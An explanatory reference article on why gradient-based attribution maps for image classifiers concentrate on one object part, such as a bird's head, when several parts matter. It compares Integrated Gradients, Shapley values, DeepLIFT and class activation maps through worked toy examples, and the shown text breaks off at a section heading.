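# Why attribution maps concentrate on one image region when several object parts matter

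## What an attribution map shows, and what it means for several parts to matter

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network today, that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each class, such as "goldfinch" or "fire engine". An attribution map gives every pixel a value that estimates how much it contributed to one of those scores. Researchers usually show the map as a heatmap. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes a convention in which red marks pixels that raise the score and blue marks pixels that lower it.

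People use such maps to check classifiers. In an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), a doctor could see which part of a scan led to a predicted condition. This only helps if the map is reasonably complete, and it may not be. For a photograph of a bird, a map may put most of its weight on the head and very little on the wing. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) already warned in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that a map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object.

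### From the class score to a map

Write $x$ for the image and $x_i$ for the value of pixel $i$. Just before its last step, the network has a raw score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. The last step, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

Gradient methods mostly start from the class score $S_c$ rather than the probability $P_c$. A probability can rise merely because the scores of rival classes fall, as Simonyan and colleagues pointed out when they generated images to maximise a class score. A map of the probability of "goldfinch" would therefore mix evidence for goldfinches with evidence against other classes, such as "fire engine".

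The gradient of the score is the list of partial derivatives $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, one per pixel. Each is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes a little and the others stay put. A single backward pass through the network yields all of them. The plain gradient map is their size:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A colour image has three values per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. Taking the absolute value hides whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

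Gradient times input keeps the sign and multiplies by the pixel value:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the map measures. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model of capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra unit of money adds far more capital in the second investment. But if someone puts 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second, the products are 10,500 and 1,000, so most of the capital comes from the first. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution because it describes tiny changes around the actual input, and the product a global attribution because it describes a feature's effect relative to a reference point (here, zero).

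The gradient and gradient times input both fail where the score has leveled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ both are zero, even though $x$ is the only variable that could have raised the function from 0 to 1.

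Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the real image $x$:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The baseline stands for the absence of evidence. For photographs it is usually a black image, to which the classifier should give a score near zero. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The average is one half, multiplied by the distance of 2 it makes 1, and $x$ gets credit for the whole rise. This holds generally, and the name for it is completeness:

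$$\sum_i IG_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over somewhere between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the parts of a bird, which depends partly on the baseline. When the baseline is black, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for a black pixel, so much of a bird's jet-black head could be missing from the map regardless of how the classifier uses it. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) shows this effect on pictures of dogs. More pixels on the dog get a nonzero score when the baseline is the opposite colour to the dog, and the background gains attribution when the baseline matches the dog.

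Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. A convolutional network, the usual kind of image classifier when the method appeared, computes stacks of feature maps, which are small grids recording where in the image some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last stack of these, $A^1, A^2, \ldots$, and give each grid a weight by averaging the gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells:

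$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU discards regions that count against the class. For the older networks VGG and AlexNet, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software then stretches to the size of the image. A small bird's head and the top of its wing may well share a cell, so Grad-CAM can blur two parts into one. The pixel-level methods tend instead to scatter their scores over many separate specks.

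### Measuring concentration

Let $a_i$ be the score of pixel $i$ in any of these maps. The attribution mass of a set of pixels $A$, such as all the pixels on the wing, is its share of the absolute scores:

$$m(A) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} |a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

The top-k pixels are the $k$ pixels with the highest scores. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) uses $k = 1000$ for photographs of flowers. That would be about 2% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size.

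A map shows concentration when a small region holds most of the mass or most of the top-k pixels. It can meet one condition without the other. For example, if a head has 1,000 pixels that each score 3 and a wing has 4,000 pixels that each score 1, the top 1,000 pixels all lie on the head, but the wing holds 4,000 of the 7,000 units of mass, or 57%. Because the cut-off removes the wing's pixels, anyone who saw only the top 1,000 would wrongly conclude that the map gave the wing no attribution.

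The most direct measure of concentration is the smallest area that holds a given share of the mass. It is found by sorting the pixels by absolute score and counting from the top until the running total reaches, say, half of the mass. Statisticians call this a minimum-volume set, and *Modelling fixation locations using spatial point processes* (2012) applies it to where people's eyes come to rest on a picture. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, report it for attributions of video classifiers, counting cells of a grid over space and time. With Integrated Gradients, 11 to 12% of the cells held half of the mass. A perfectly even map would need 50%, but their random control needed 29%, as would scores drawn uniformly between zero and one. Even noise therefore looks somewhat concentrated on this measure, so 29% is the right baseline, not 50%.

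The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, puts the whole distribution into one number. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest, $v_1 \le \ldots \le v_n$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_j (2j - n - 1)\, v_j}{n \sum_j v_j}$$

The index is 0 when all pixels score the same and close to 1 when a single pixel has all the attribution. Kamath and colleagues note that Chalasani and colleagues (2020) used changes in this index to judge how sparse a network's attributions had become.

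Neither number depends on where the pixels are. That is a serious gap when the question is whether a map covers both head and wing, and a measure of distance fills it. One such measure is the average distance of the pixels from the map's centre, with each pixel weighted by its mass. The centre is the average position of the pixels, weighted in the same way. Wang and colleagues use a related measure that divides each pixel's share by its distance from the centre and adds up the results within a box around the object, so a higher value means more concentration. Pixels very close to the centre dominate this sum, and the plain average distance is easier to interpret.

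A strip of ten pixels shows the difference. Suppose two pixels score 5 and the rest score 0. If the two are neighbours, one pixel in ten holds half of the mass, the Gini index is 0.8, and the average distance from the centre of mass is half a pixel. If they are at opposite ends of the strip, the first two figures stay the same, but the average distance rises to 4.5 pixels.

Another way to account for position is to check whether the high-scoring pixels are connected. *Steering Generative Models for Accessibility* (2026), a paper on easy-to-read pictograms and visual attention maps, takes the smallest set of pixels holding 20% of the mass and computes how much of that mass lies in the largest connected patch. Trędowicz and colleagues measure the share of top-ranked cells that have at least one top-ranked neighbour, which was about 0.5 for Integrated Gradients and 0.9 for their own method.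 But a map with one solid patch on the head and another on the wing would get a full score on this neighbour measure, and so would a map with only the head patch, so the measure cannot show whether a part is missing.

Researchers disagree on whether concentration is good. Wang and colleagues treat a higher value as a better result. Trędowicz and colleagues in effect do the same by marking the most concentrated method as the best in their comparison. But they add that concentration does not prove that a map is faithful to the model, since a fixed blob in the middle of the frame, drawn without reference to the video, gets a perfect neighbour count.

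### Brittleness, and the claim

Kamath and colleagues regard concentration as a weakness because concentrated maps can be brittle. A map is brittle if a small change to the image alters the map a great deal while the predicted class stays the same. The change to the image is usually too small for a person to notice. In their flower experiments, no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

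The common yardstick is top-k overlap. Let $S_k$ be the top-k pixels before the change and $T_k$ the top-k pixels after it. Then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S_k \cap T_k|}{k}$$

Suppose $k = 5$ and the top pixels are in one row of the image, in columns 40 to 44, on the bird's head. After the change they are in columns 42 to 46. Columns 42, 43 and 44 are in both sets, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. The overlap would be 0 if the top pixels had moved to the wing, but also if they had moved five columns along, to 45 to 49, and stayed on the head. Top-k overlap counts only shared pixels and ignores distance, so an overlap of 0 doesn't show whether the map now points to a different part. Two unrelated maps share $k/n$ of their top pixels on average, where $n$ is the number of pixels in the image. For 1,000 pixels out of 50,176, that chance level is about 0.02.

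There are alternatives. Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations compare the order of all the pixels instead of the membership of a short list. Wang and colleagues use a stricter, mathematical notion, under which a map $g$ is robust around $x$ if, for every image $z$ within a set distance of $x$,

$$\|g(z) - g(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|z - x\|$$

A small $\lambda$ means that the map cannot change much faster than the image does.

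Kamath and colleagues claim that attribution maps appear fragile mainly because overlap measures penalize harmless local shifts and because attribution can concentrate in one small region even when an image has several important parts. They say this concentration makes a map more vulnerable to attack, and they propose choosing top pixels that are spread apart to reduce this vulnerability.

### Four ways for a head and a wing to matter

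The phrase "several important parts" is imprecise. Suppose a classifier has a part score $h$ for the head and $w$ for the wing, each equal to 1 when the part is visible and 0 when it is covered. At least four different classifiers that use these two scores fit the phrase.

| Situation | Class score | Both visible | Head only | Wing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parts add up | $h + w$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
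| Each part is sufficient | $\max(h, w)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The parts are jointly needed | $\min(h, w)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The wing predicts the class, but the model ignores it | $h$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the head and wing each add 1 to the score, a map with all its mass on the head leaves out half of the total. This is the simplest kind of incompleteness, and its size depends on how much the omitted part adds. If the wing added only 0.05, a map with nearly all its mass on the head would be about right.

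When the parts are individually sufficient, either the head or the wing alone keeps the score at 1. A head-only map then gives one good reason for the prediction but omits another that is equally good. Covering one part at a time does not expose the omission, because the score changes only when both parts are hidden. Ancona and colleagues found a similar effect when they slid grey patches over an image and recorded the change in the score. The result depended heavily on patch size, and only the larger patches brought out the main subject. Redundancy among neighbouring pixels would produce that pattern, though their test did not isolate it as the cause.

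When two parts are jointly needed, by contrast, hiding either one destroys the prediction, so a head-only map omits something essential. How to divide the credit between such parts is debatable. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all of the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value, which sets the output. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, gives each half. The researchers call preferring one answer to the other "somewhat subjective". Giving $x_1$ all of the credit seems fair if the aim is to find the bottleneck, but it is incomplete if the aim is to list the parts that the prediction depends on, which is how people mostly read a heatmap of a bird.

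In the last situation, the concentrated map is correct. A birdwatcher may rely on the wing to identify the species, but this classifier's score does not depend on it. Sundararajan and colleagues' Sensitivity(b) axiom requires zero attribution for any input that a function does not use, so a map that assigned some attribution to the wing would be wrong, even though it would look more sensible.

A head-only map is possible in all four cases, so the map cannot settle which of them holds, and neither can a person's list of the parts that ought to matter. The pattern of scores in the table distinguishes the cases, especially the "wing only" column, where a classifier that can use either part keeps its score and one that ignores the wing loses it. Measuring that column for a real network requires covering the head in a real photograph. A bird with a grey rectangle for a head is unlike anything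 in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because of this difficulty. They could not think of an empirical test that separated the side effects of altering an image from faults in the model or the attribution method.

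## What gradients assign to two parts: a worked derivation

A toy classifier avoids the problems of covering parts of a real photograph, because we can calculate each attribution method's result directly from the classifier's formula. Suppose the classifier detects a bird's head with a part score of $h = 1.0$ and its wing with a part score of $w = 0.9$. Both scores are 0 for the baseline, a black image, and the class score depends only on $h$ and $w$. The head-and-wing calculations below are original to this reference and apply published definitions to invented numbers.

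Three of the classifiers, $h + w$, $\max(h, w)$ and $\min(h, w)$, are in the table of situations above. The fourth, $\min(1, h + w)$, adds the two parts and caps the sum at 1. It is a simple model of saturation, where a network already has enough evidence and more no longer raises the score.

### Three ways to divide the score

The gradient and Integrated Gradients need no new definition. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a cost or a payoff among players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe it as a procedure. Put the players in a random order, add them one at a time, and credit each player with the average change in the payoff at the moment it joins. As a formula, with $N$ for the set of all players and $v(S)$ for the payoff of a group $S$:

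$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N| - |S| - 1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

For a classifier, the players are the inputs, and $v(S)$ is the class score when the inputs in $S$ have their real values and the others have their baseline values. Sundararajan and Najmi call this Baseline Shapley. It is the same as the Shapley–Shubik method mentioned above.

Two parts can join in two orders. Under $\max(h, w)$, if the head joins first, it raises the score from 0 to 1.0 and the wing then adds nothing. If the wing joins first, it raises the score to 0.9 and the head adds the remaining 0.1. The head's average contribution is $(1.0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55$ and the wing's is $(0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45$.

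Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1.0, 0.9)$. The head's score is higher than the wing's all along this line, so under max the slope is 1 for the head and 0 for the wing, and the head gets the full 1.0. Under min, the slopes are swapped, and the wing gets the full 0.9. Under the capped sum, both slopes are 1 until the total reaches 1, $1/1.9$ or about 53% of the way along, and 0 after that. The head therefore gets $0.53 \times 1.0$ and the wing $0.53 \times 0.9$.

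| Class score | Output | Gradient (head, wing) | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h + w$ | 1.9 | (1, 1) | (1.0, 0.9) | (1.0, 0.9) |
| $\max(h, w)$ | 1.0 | (1, 0) | (1.0, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| $\min(h, w)$ | 0.9 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.9) | (0.45, 0.45) |
| $\min(1, h + w)$ | 1.0 | (0, 0) | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.55, 0.45) |

When the score is the sum of the parts' contributions, the methods agree and the map covers both parts. When the score is the maximum instead, Integrated Gradients highlights only the head, although the wing alone would have kept the score at 0.9. It would give the same attributions, $(1.0, 0)$, for a classifier that ignores the wing, so in this example it does not distinguish a redundant part from an unused one. The Shapley value distinguishes them because it includes the score of a bird with a wing and no head.

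The Shapley value has its own limitation, since it is the same for max and for the capped sum. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) explains why: Baseline Shapley values depend only on the corners of the input space, where each input is fully at either its real value or its baseline. Max and the capped sum agree at all four corners (0, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0) and differ only in between.

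### Saturation hides both parts

In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use the capped sum to argue against gradients. They set two inputs to 1 in a small network whose output stops rising once the inputs sum to 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient is zero for both, so neither method identifies either input as important.

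Their own method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. At a ReLU, it multiplies by the change in output divided by the change in input, instead of by the slope at the current point. In the bird example, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −0.9 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio is $1/1.9$, so the parts get 0.53 and 0.47, as with Integrated Gradients.

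So saturation alone does not make Integrated Gradients concentrate on one part. It reduces the plain gradient to zero for both the head and the wing. But a real network's output is seldom perfectly flat, and a heatmap rescales the remaining gradient, which may lie in an unimportant region.

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) documented this in Inception, an image classifier. As thirty random photographs were brightened from black to their normal level, the probability of the top class flattened out for every photograph, for most of them at about a fifth of normal brightness. The raw score before the softmax flattened too. In a picture of a reflex camera, most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas changed the probability of "reflex camera" from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the prediction did not depend on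 the pixels that the map had highlighted there.

How common saturation is depends on the data. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and they inferred that saturation was rare there. When Integrated Gradients omits a wing, the omission needs an explanation other than saturation. One possibility is a max operation, in which the part with the higher score blocks the other part's route to the output.

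### How a tie makes the mass jump

Suppose a slight change to the image lowers $h$ from 1.0 to 0.94 and raises $w$ from 0.9 to 0.96. Under max, the output falls only from 1.0 to 0.96, but Integrated Gradients goes from $(1.0, 0)$ to $(0, 0.96)$, moving all the attribution from the head to the wing. The Shapley values go from $(0.55, 0.45)$ to $(0.47, 0.49)$. Under min, Integrated Gradients moves all the attribution from the wing to the head. Under the capped sum, it shifts only slightly, from $(0.53, 0.47)$ to $(0.49, 0.51)$.

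How large must a change to the image be to cause such a jump? Let $d$ be the size of the change, and suppose that it can alter the head's score by at most $L_h d$ and the wing's by at most $L_w d$. For the wing to overtake the head, the change must close the gap between them. It does so fastest if the head falls at its maximum rate while the wing rises at its own, which closes the gap by $(L_h + L_w)\,d$. A jump therefore requires

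$$d \ge \frac{h - w}{L_h + L_w}$$

This derivation is also this reference's own. Suppose that each part score changes by at most 0.0075 when colour values may move by one level on the 0 to 255 scale. Even if the two scores move toward each other at that rate, closing a gap of 0.1 takes at least 6.7 levels, which is within the limit of 8 that Kamath and colleagues set in their flower experiments. A gap of 0.5 would take at least 33. The real distances may be larger, since a change that weakens the head need not strengthen the wing.

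A map that is concentrated because of a max is therefore at risk of this jump only near a tie. If the wing scored 0.2 instead of 0.9, the map would be just as concentrated, but a small change could not move its mass to the wing. How close counts as "near" depends on the rates $L_h$ and $L_w$. If a network reacts strongly to tiny changes in pixels, even a lead that looks large may be easy to overturn. The condition also covers only jumps between parts. Mass can move within the head as well, and the accounts of fragility based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, deal with that case.

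An exact max between two parts is probably rare in a trained network, so it is worth checking a softer version:

$$S = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(e^{\beta h} + e^{\beta w}\big)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer this comes to a true max. The head's share of the gradient is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta(h - w)})$. With $\beta = 10$, that share is 73% before the change and 45% after it. If $h - w$ had started at 0.5, the same change would have cut the share only from 99% to 98%. With $\beta = 100$ and the original part scores, the share falls from nearly 100% to 12%.

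For a given $\beta$, then, the more concentrated map is the more stable one. The map is both concentrated and brittle when the competition between the parts is sharp and their scores are close. In this model at least, sharp competition causes both properties, rather than concentration causing brittleness, but the map is brittle only if a small change could make the scores tie.

Integrated Gradients is somewhat less prone to jumps than the plain gradient, which jumps wherever the two parts tie in the image itself. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over the image and all its dimmed versions. It jumps in the example because the part scores grow in proportion, so parts that tie in the full image also tie in every dimmed version. In a real network, the scores need not grow in proportion. Suppose that as a photograph brightens from black, the wing has the higher score until both parts reach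 0.5, and the head has the higher score from there up to 1.0. If the parts share no pixels, the wing's pixels and the head's pixels each get 0.5, even under a strict max. A slight change to the photograph would move the crossing point, and therefore the attributions, only slightly.

The reflex camera picture offers weak evidence of such crossings. At low brightness, the pixels with the highest gradients were on the camera, and the region above it gained importance only as the picture brightened.

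The protection is incomplete. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, show that for networks containing max or ReLU, Integrated Gradients may fail to be Lipschitz, meaning that no finite $\lambda$ limits how fast the map changes relative to the image. At the tie between head and wing, for example, an arbitrarily small change can move a whole unit of attribution. They also show that if the network's gradient is Lipschitz, so is Integrated Gradients.

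Slightly rounding off the corners of a network doesn't fix the problem. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the attributions for ReLU and max networks coincide with those for softplus approximations, which replace the corners with smooth curves. An approximation close enough to reproduce the attributions on both sides of a tie must also reproduce the near-jump between them. Only substantial rounding, or averaging the map over noisy copies of the image, helps.

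A single part can also cause a jump. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a ReLU that outputs 0 until its input reaches 10. When the input rises from just below 10 to just above it, the output barely changes, but gradient times input jumps from 0 to about 10. A wing detector with a threshold like this could therefore start to dominate the map without any change in the head. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients avoid this jump because they measure the output's change from the reference, which is still tiny.

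### Concentration from ranking alone

A top-k cut-off can hide a part even if no part blocks another. For example, an additive classifier might output $h + w$, where $h$ is the average of the head's 200 pixels and $w$ is the average of the wing's 2,000 pixels. If every pixel has the value 1, both part scores are 1. By the chain rule, gradient times input assigns $1/200 = 0.005$ to each head pixel and $1/2000 = 0.0005$ to each wing pixel. Each part receives half of the total attribution, but the top 200 pixels are all on the head.

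The selection changes with $k$ even though the classifier stays the same. At $k = 400$ the parts look equal, and at $k = 1000$ the wing has 80% of the selected pixels.

This kind of concentration is stable. If a change to the image lowered the head's mass by a fifth and raised the wing's by a fifth, the head's pixels would score 0.004 and the wing's 0.0006, and the same 200 pixels would still rank highest.

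The larger selection is more sensitive to small changes. With $k = 1000$, the wing supplies 800 of its 2,000 practically tied pixels. If a tiny change shuffled their order at random, about 320 of the 800 would stay in the selection, and the top-k overlap would fall to $(200 + 320)/1000 = 0.52$ with no mass moving between the parts. In this example the concentrated selection is robust and the one that covers both parts looks brittle, the opposite of what one would expect if concentration caused the brittleness.

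Attribution mass, by contrast, is sensitive to outliers. If 50 pixels in an image of 50,176 score 1,000 each and the rest score 1, those 50 pixels have 49.9% of the mass.

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem with real maps in *Restricting the Flow*. They tested how well attribution methods locate an object, using 11,849 ImageNet photographs with the object marked by a box. For a box of $n$ pixels, they counted how many of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. They also considered measuring the share of total attribution inside the box. Plain gradient maps had the highest share for the ResNet-50 network, because a few pixels with extreme scores dominated the sum. But only 26% of these maps' $n$ highest-scoring pixels fell inside the box, against 17% for random scores and 37% for Integrated Gradients. A large share of mass in one region may therefore come from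 a few pixels, so it is safer to report mass and rank together.

### The dispute over max and min

For min, Sundararajan and colleagues offer little defence of giving one part all the credit beyond calling the smaller input the "critical variable". The idea is sensible, because with $h = 1.0$ and $w = 0.9$, a slightly stronger wing would raise the score but a slightly stronger head would not.

The objections to the Shapley alternative are mostly practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and adding them one at a time in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, compared with 20 to 300 for Integrated Gradients. The calculation also requires images that mix real pixels with baseline ones, and these may be unlike anything in the training data. Computation is hardly an issue if credit is divided among parts instead of pixels, because two parts need only four images and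 ten parts need 1,024. But someone has to outline the parts, and the mixed images may still be unlike the training data.

Shrikumar and colleagues disagree. They call it misleading to give all of min's credit to one input, because this can hide that both inputs are relevant. They propose a DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, that treats the positive and negative influences on a neuron separately and averages over the order in which they are added.

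The minimum of $h$ and $w$ equals $h - \mathrm{ReLU}(h - w)$. The ReLU receives $+1.0$ from the head and $-0.9$ from the wing. The head's input raises the ReLU's output by 1.0 if it is added first and by 0.1 if it is added second, for an average of 0.55. The wing's input has no effect if it is added first and lowers the output by 0.9 if it is added second, for an average of $-0.45$. Since the formula subtracts the ReLU from $h$, the head gets $1.0 - 0.55 = 0.45$ and the wing gets $0 - (-0.45) = 0.45$, which are the Shapley values.

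Shrikumar and colleagues also have some evidence that the problem occurs in a trained network. They generated artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters and inserted two short patterns, to which the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind. Equal numbers of sequences contained both patterns, only the first, only the second and neither. One of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences with both. In these sequences, Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the simpler form of DeepLIFT occasionally gave a clear TAL1 pattern a total score of zero or less. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel never did. The result shows that the failure can happen, but a small network trained on simulated data gives little indication of how often it happens with photographs.

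RevealCancel helps less with max. Shrikumar and colleagues leave open how best to handle max operations, beyond simply using the gradients, so the attributions can depend on how the network is wired. If a network computes max as $w + \mathrm{ReLU}(h - w)$, RevealCancel gives $(0.55, 0.45)$. If it computes the same function with a single max unit and the gradient rule applies there, the result is $(1.0, 0)$. Sundararajan and colleagues object to this kind of dependence in DeepLIFT, since one of their axioms requires equal attributions for networks that compute the same function.

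Sundararajan and Najmi list two other axioms on which Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients differ. Demand monotonicity applies to functions that never fall when a feature rises, and requires that raising the feature's value, with everything else fixed, never reduces its attribution. Proportionality applies when the score depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, and requires attributions proportional to the inputs' values. According to *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021), Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity and Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality, while both satisfy other axioms, including symmetry, linearity and zero attribution for unused inputs.

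In the bird example, suppose the class score is the min of the two part scores, and the wing's score rises from 0.9 to 1.1 while the head's stays at 1.0. The class score rises from 0.9 to 1.0, but Integrated Gradients cuts the wing's credit from 0.9 to 0. This violates demand monotonicity and is an odd result for someone who wants to know whether the wing matters. The Shapley value raises the wing's credit from 0.45 to 0.5. Under the capped sum, Integrated Gradients divides the credit between head and wing in the ratio 1.0 to 0.9, as proportionality requires, while the Shapley value gives the head a slightly larger share.

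Under max, giving all the credit to the head breaks neither rule, because a stronger wing signal never lowers the wing's credit. Demand monotonicity is therefore an argument against concentration only when both parts are needed. It does not rule out the classic head-only map, which arises when either part is sufficient alone.

Claims that Integrated Gradients is the uniquely correct method do not settle it either, because they depend on which axioms one accepts. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only methods that, like Integrated Gradients, add up gradients along a path can satisfy their axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem behind this argument comes from the study of cost sharing, where serving more demand never lowers the total cost. A classifier's score can fall as well as rise, and they give a counterexample for such functions, then repair the claim by adding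 an axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since found four different sets of axioms that each single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods.

The Shapley value is arguably better for listing the parts that a prediction could rest on, because it gives the wing credit under both max and min. But a map of $(0.55, 0.45)$ for max, where either part would be enough, looks much like one of $(0.45, 0.45)$ for min, where the prediction needs both. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues describe this as a limitation of all attributions to individual inputs, because the scores can't represent how inputs combine.

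Methods that don't use gradients at the image can have the same problem with redundant parts. Schulz and colleagues add noise inside the network and look for the least information that preserves the prediction. A region that gets zero bits is guaranteed to be unnecessary. Under max, though, the wing is unnecessary if the head is present, and the head is almost unnecessary if the wing is present. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that when an image shows several instances of an object, their method may discard some of the evidence for the class.

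### Why one map cannot do both jobs

Much of the argument over max and min arises because people expect one map to show both how the score would respond to a small change and how the whole score divides among the inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that in general no map can do both for piecewise-linear networks, such as those built from ReLUs.

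Their version of local sensitivity, which they call weak dependence, concerns the regions of input space where the network is a linear function. Within one such region, the map must stay the same and depend only on that function's coefficients. Their version of completeness is looser than the one given above, requiring only that the score can be recovered from the map and the image.

The proof is a counting argument. A linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ slopes and one constant, which makes $D + 1$ numbers, but a map has only $D$. Under weak dependence, some functions with different coefficients must therefore share the same map. Since these functions give different scores, the map is not enough to recover the right score.

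The conflict appears in a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. At both $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(4, 4)$, the slope for $x_1$ is three times the slope for $x_2$. But Integrated Gradients gives $(2.5, 3.5)$ at the nearer point and $(10, 6)$ at the farther one, so the ranking of the inputs flips. This happens because the early part of the line from the origin, where $x_2$ has the larger slope, contributes a larger share of the total at the nearer point.

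The theorem applies to the capped sum, which equals 1 throughout its flat region. A locally faithful map would therefore have to be the same at $(1.0, 0.9)$ and $(0.9, 1.0)$. But Integrated Gradients gives the larger share to the head at one point and to the wing at the other.

Srinivas and Fleuret's impossibility result does not apply to max or min, because their proof excludes functions without constant terms, and in these two the constants are zero. Under max, the gradient is $(1, 0)$, and multiplying it by the part scores and summing recovers the score of 1.0. The head-only map therefore meets both requirements but still leaves out a wing that could have supported the prediction by itself, so the impossibility result does not explain the omission.

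Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by also giving credit to the network's constants, or biases. For the capped sum, written as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - h - w)$, this assigns the entire score to the constant 1 and nothing to the head or the wing. The attribution is exact, but it doesn't show which part of the bird mattered. For image networks, they turn the bias terms into a heatmap. A convolutional layer applies the same bias at every position, but the gradient that multiplies it varies by position, so the products form a map. They acknowledge that this map is an approximation and, like any other map, cannot meet both requirements.

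## Evidence from object localisation: how training favours one part

The formulas for a head and a wing show what a map does with a given classifier, but not which kind of classifier training produces. Much of the evidence on that comes from weakly supervised object localisation, which means finding objects with a network trained only on class labels. Labelling a photograph "bird" takes much less work than drawing a box around the bird, so researchers train an ordinary classifier on the labels and then turn one of its attribution maps into a box.

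The usual method comes from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015). It keeps every cell of the map above 20% of the map's maximum, takes the largest connected patch and draws the tightest box around it. The box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a hand-drawn box, meaning the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is more than 50%. A heatmap that highlights only a bird's head produces a box that is too small and counts as an error, though the heatmap may look fine to a casual viewer.

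Such errors were common. The maps Zhou and colleagues printed for "hen" and "briard", a sheepdog, highlight the animal's head. *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2018) shows birds for which the older maps highlight only the head.

These maps are class activation maps, or CAMs, the predecessor of Grad-CAM. They require a network that averages each of its last feature maps $A^k$ over the $Z$ cells of the grid and then adds up the averages with learned weights $\omega_k^c$. The order of the two sums can be swapped, which gives one value per cell:

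$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k \omega_k^c A^k_{uv}, \qquad S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v)$$

The class score is the average of the map's cells, so the classifier is additive at this last stage, and the max and min problems of the toy examples cannot arise. If the cells over the wing are near zero, they add almost nothing to the score.

A cell in the last layer receives information from a large area of the image, so a high value over the head may depend partly on the wing. The 20% cut-off, like a top-k cut-off, can also remove a part whose many weak cells add up to a large share of the score.

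### Why training settles on one part

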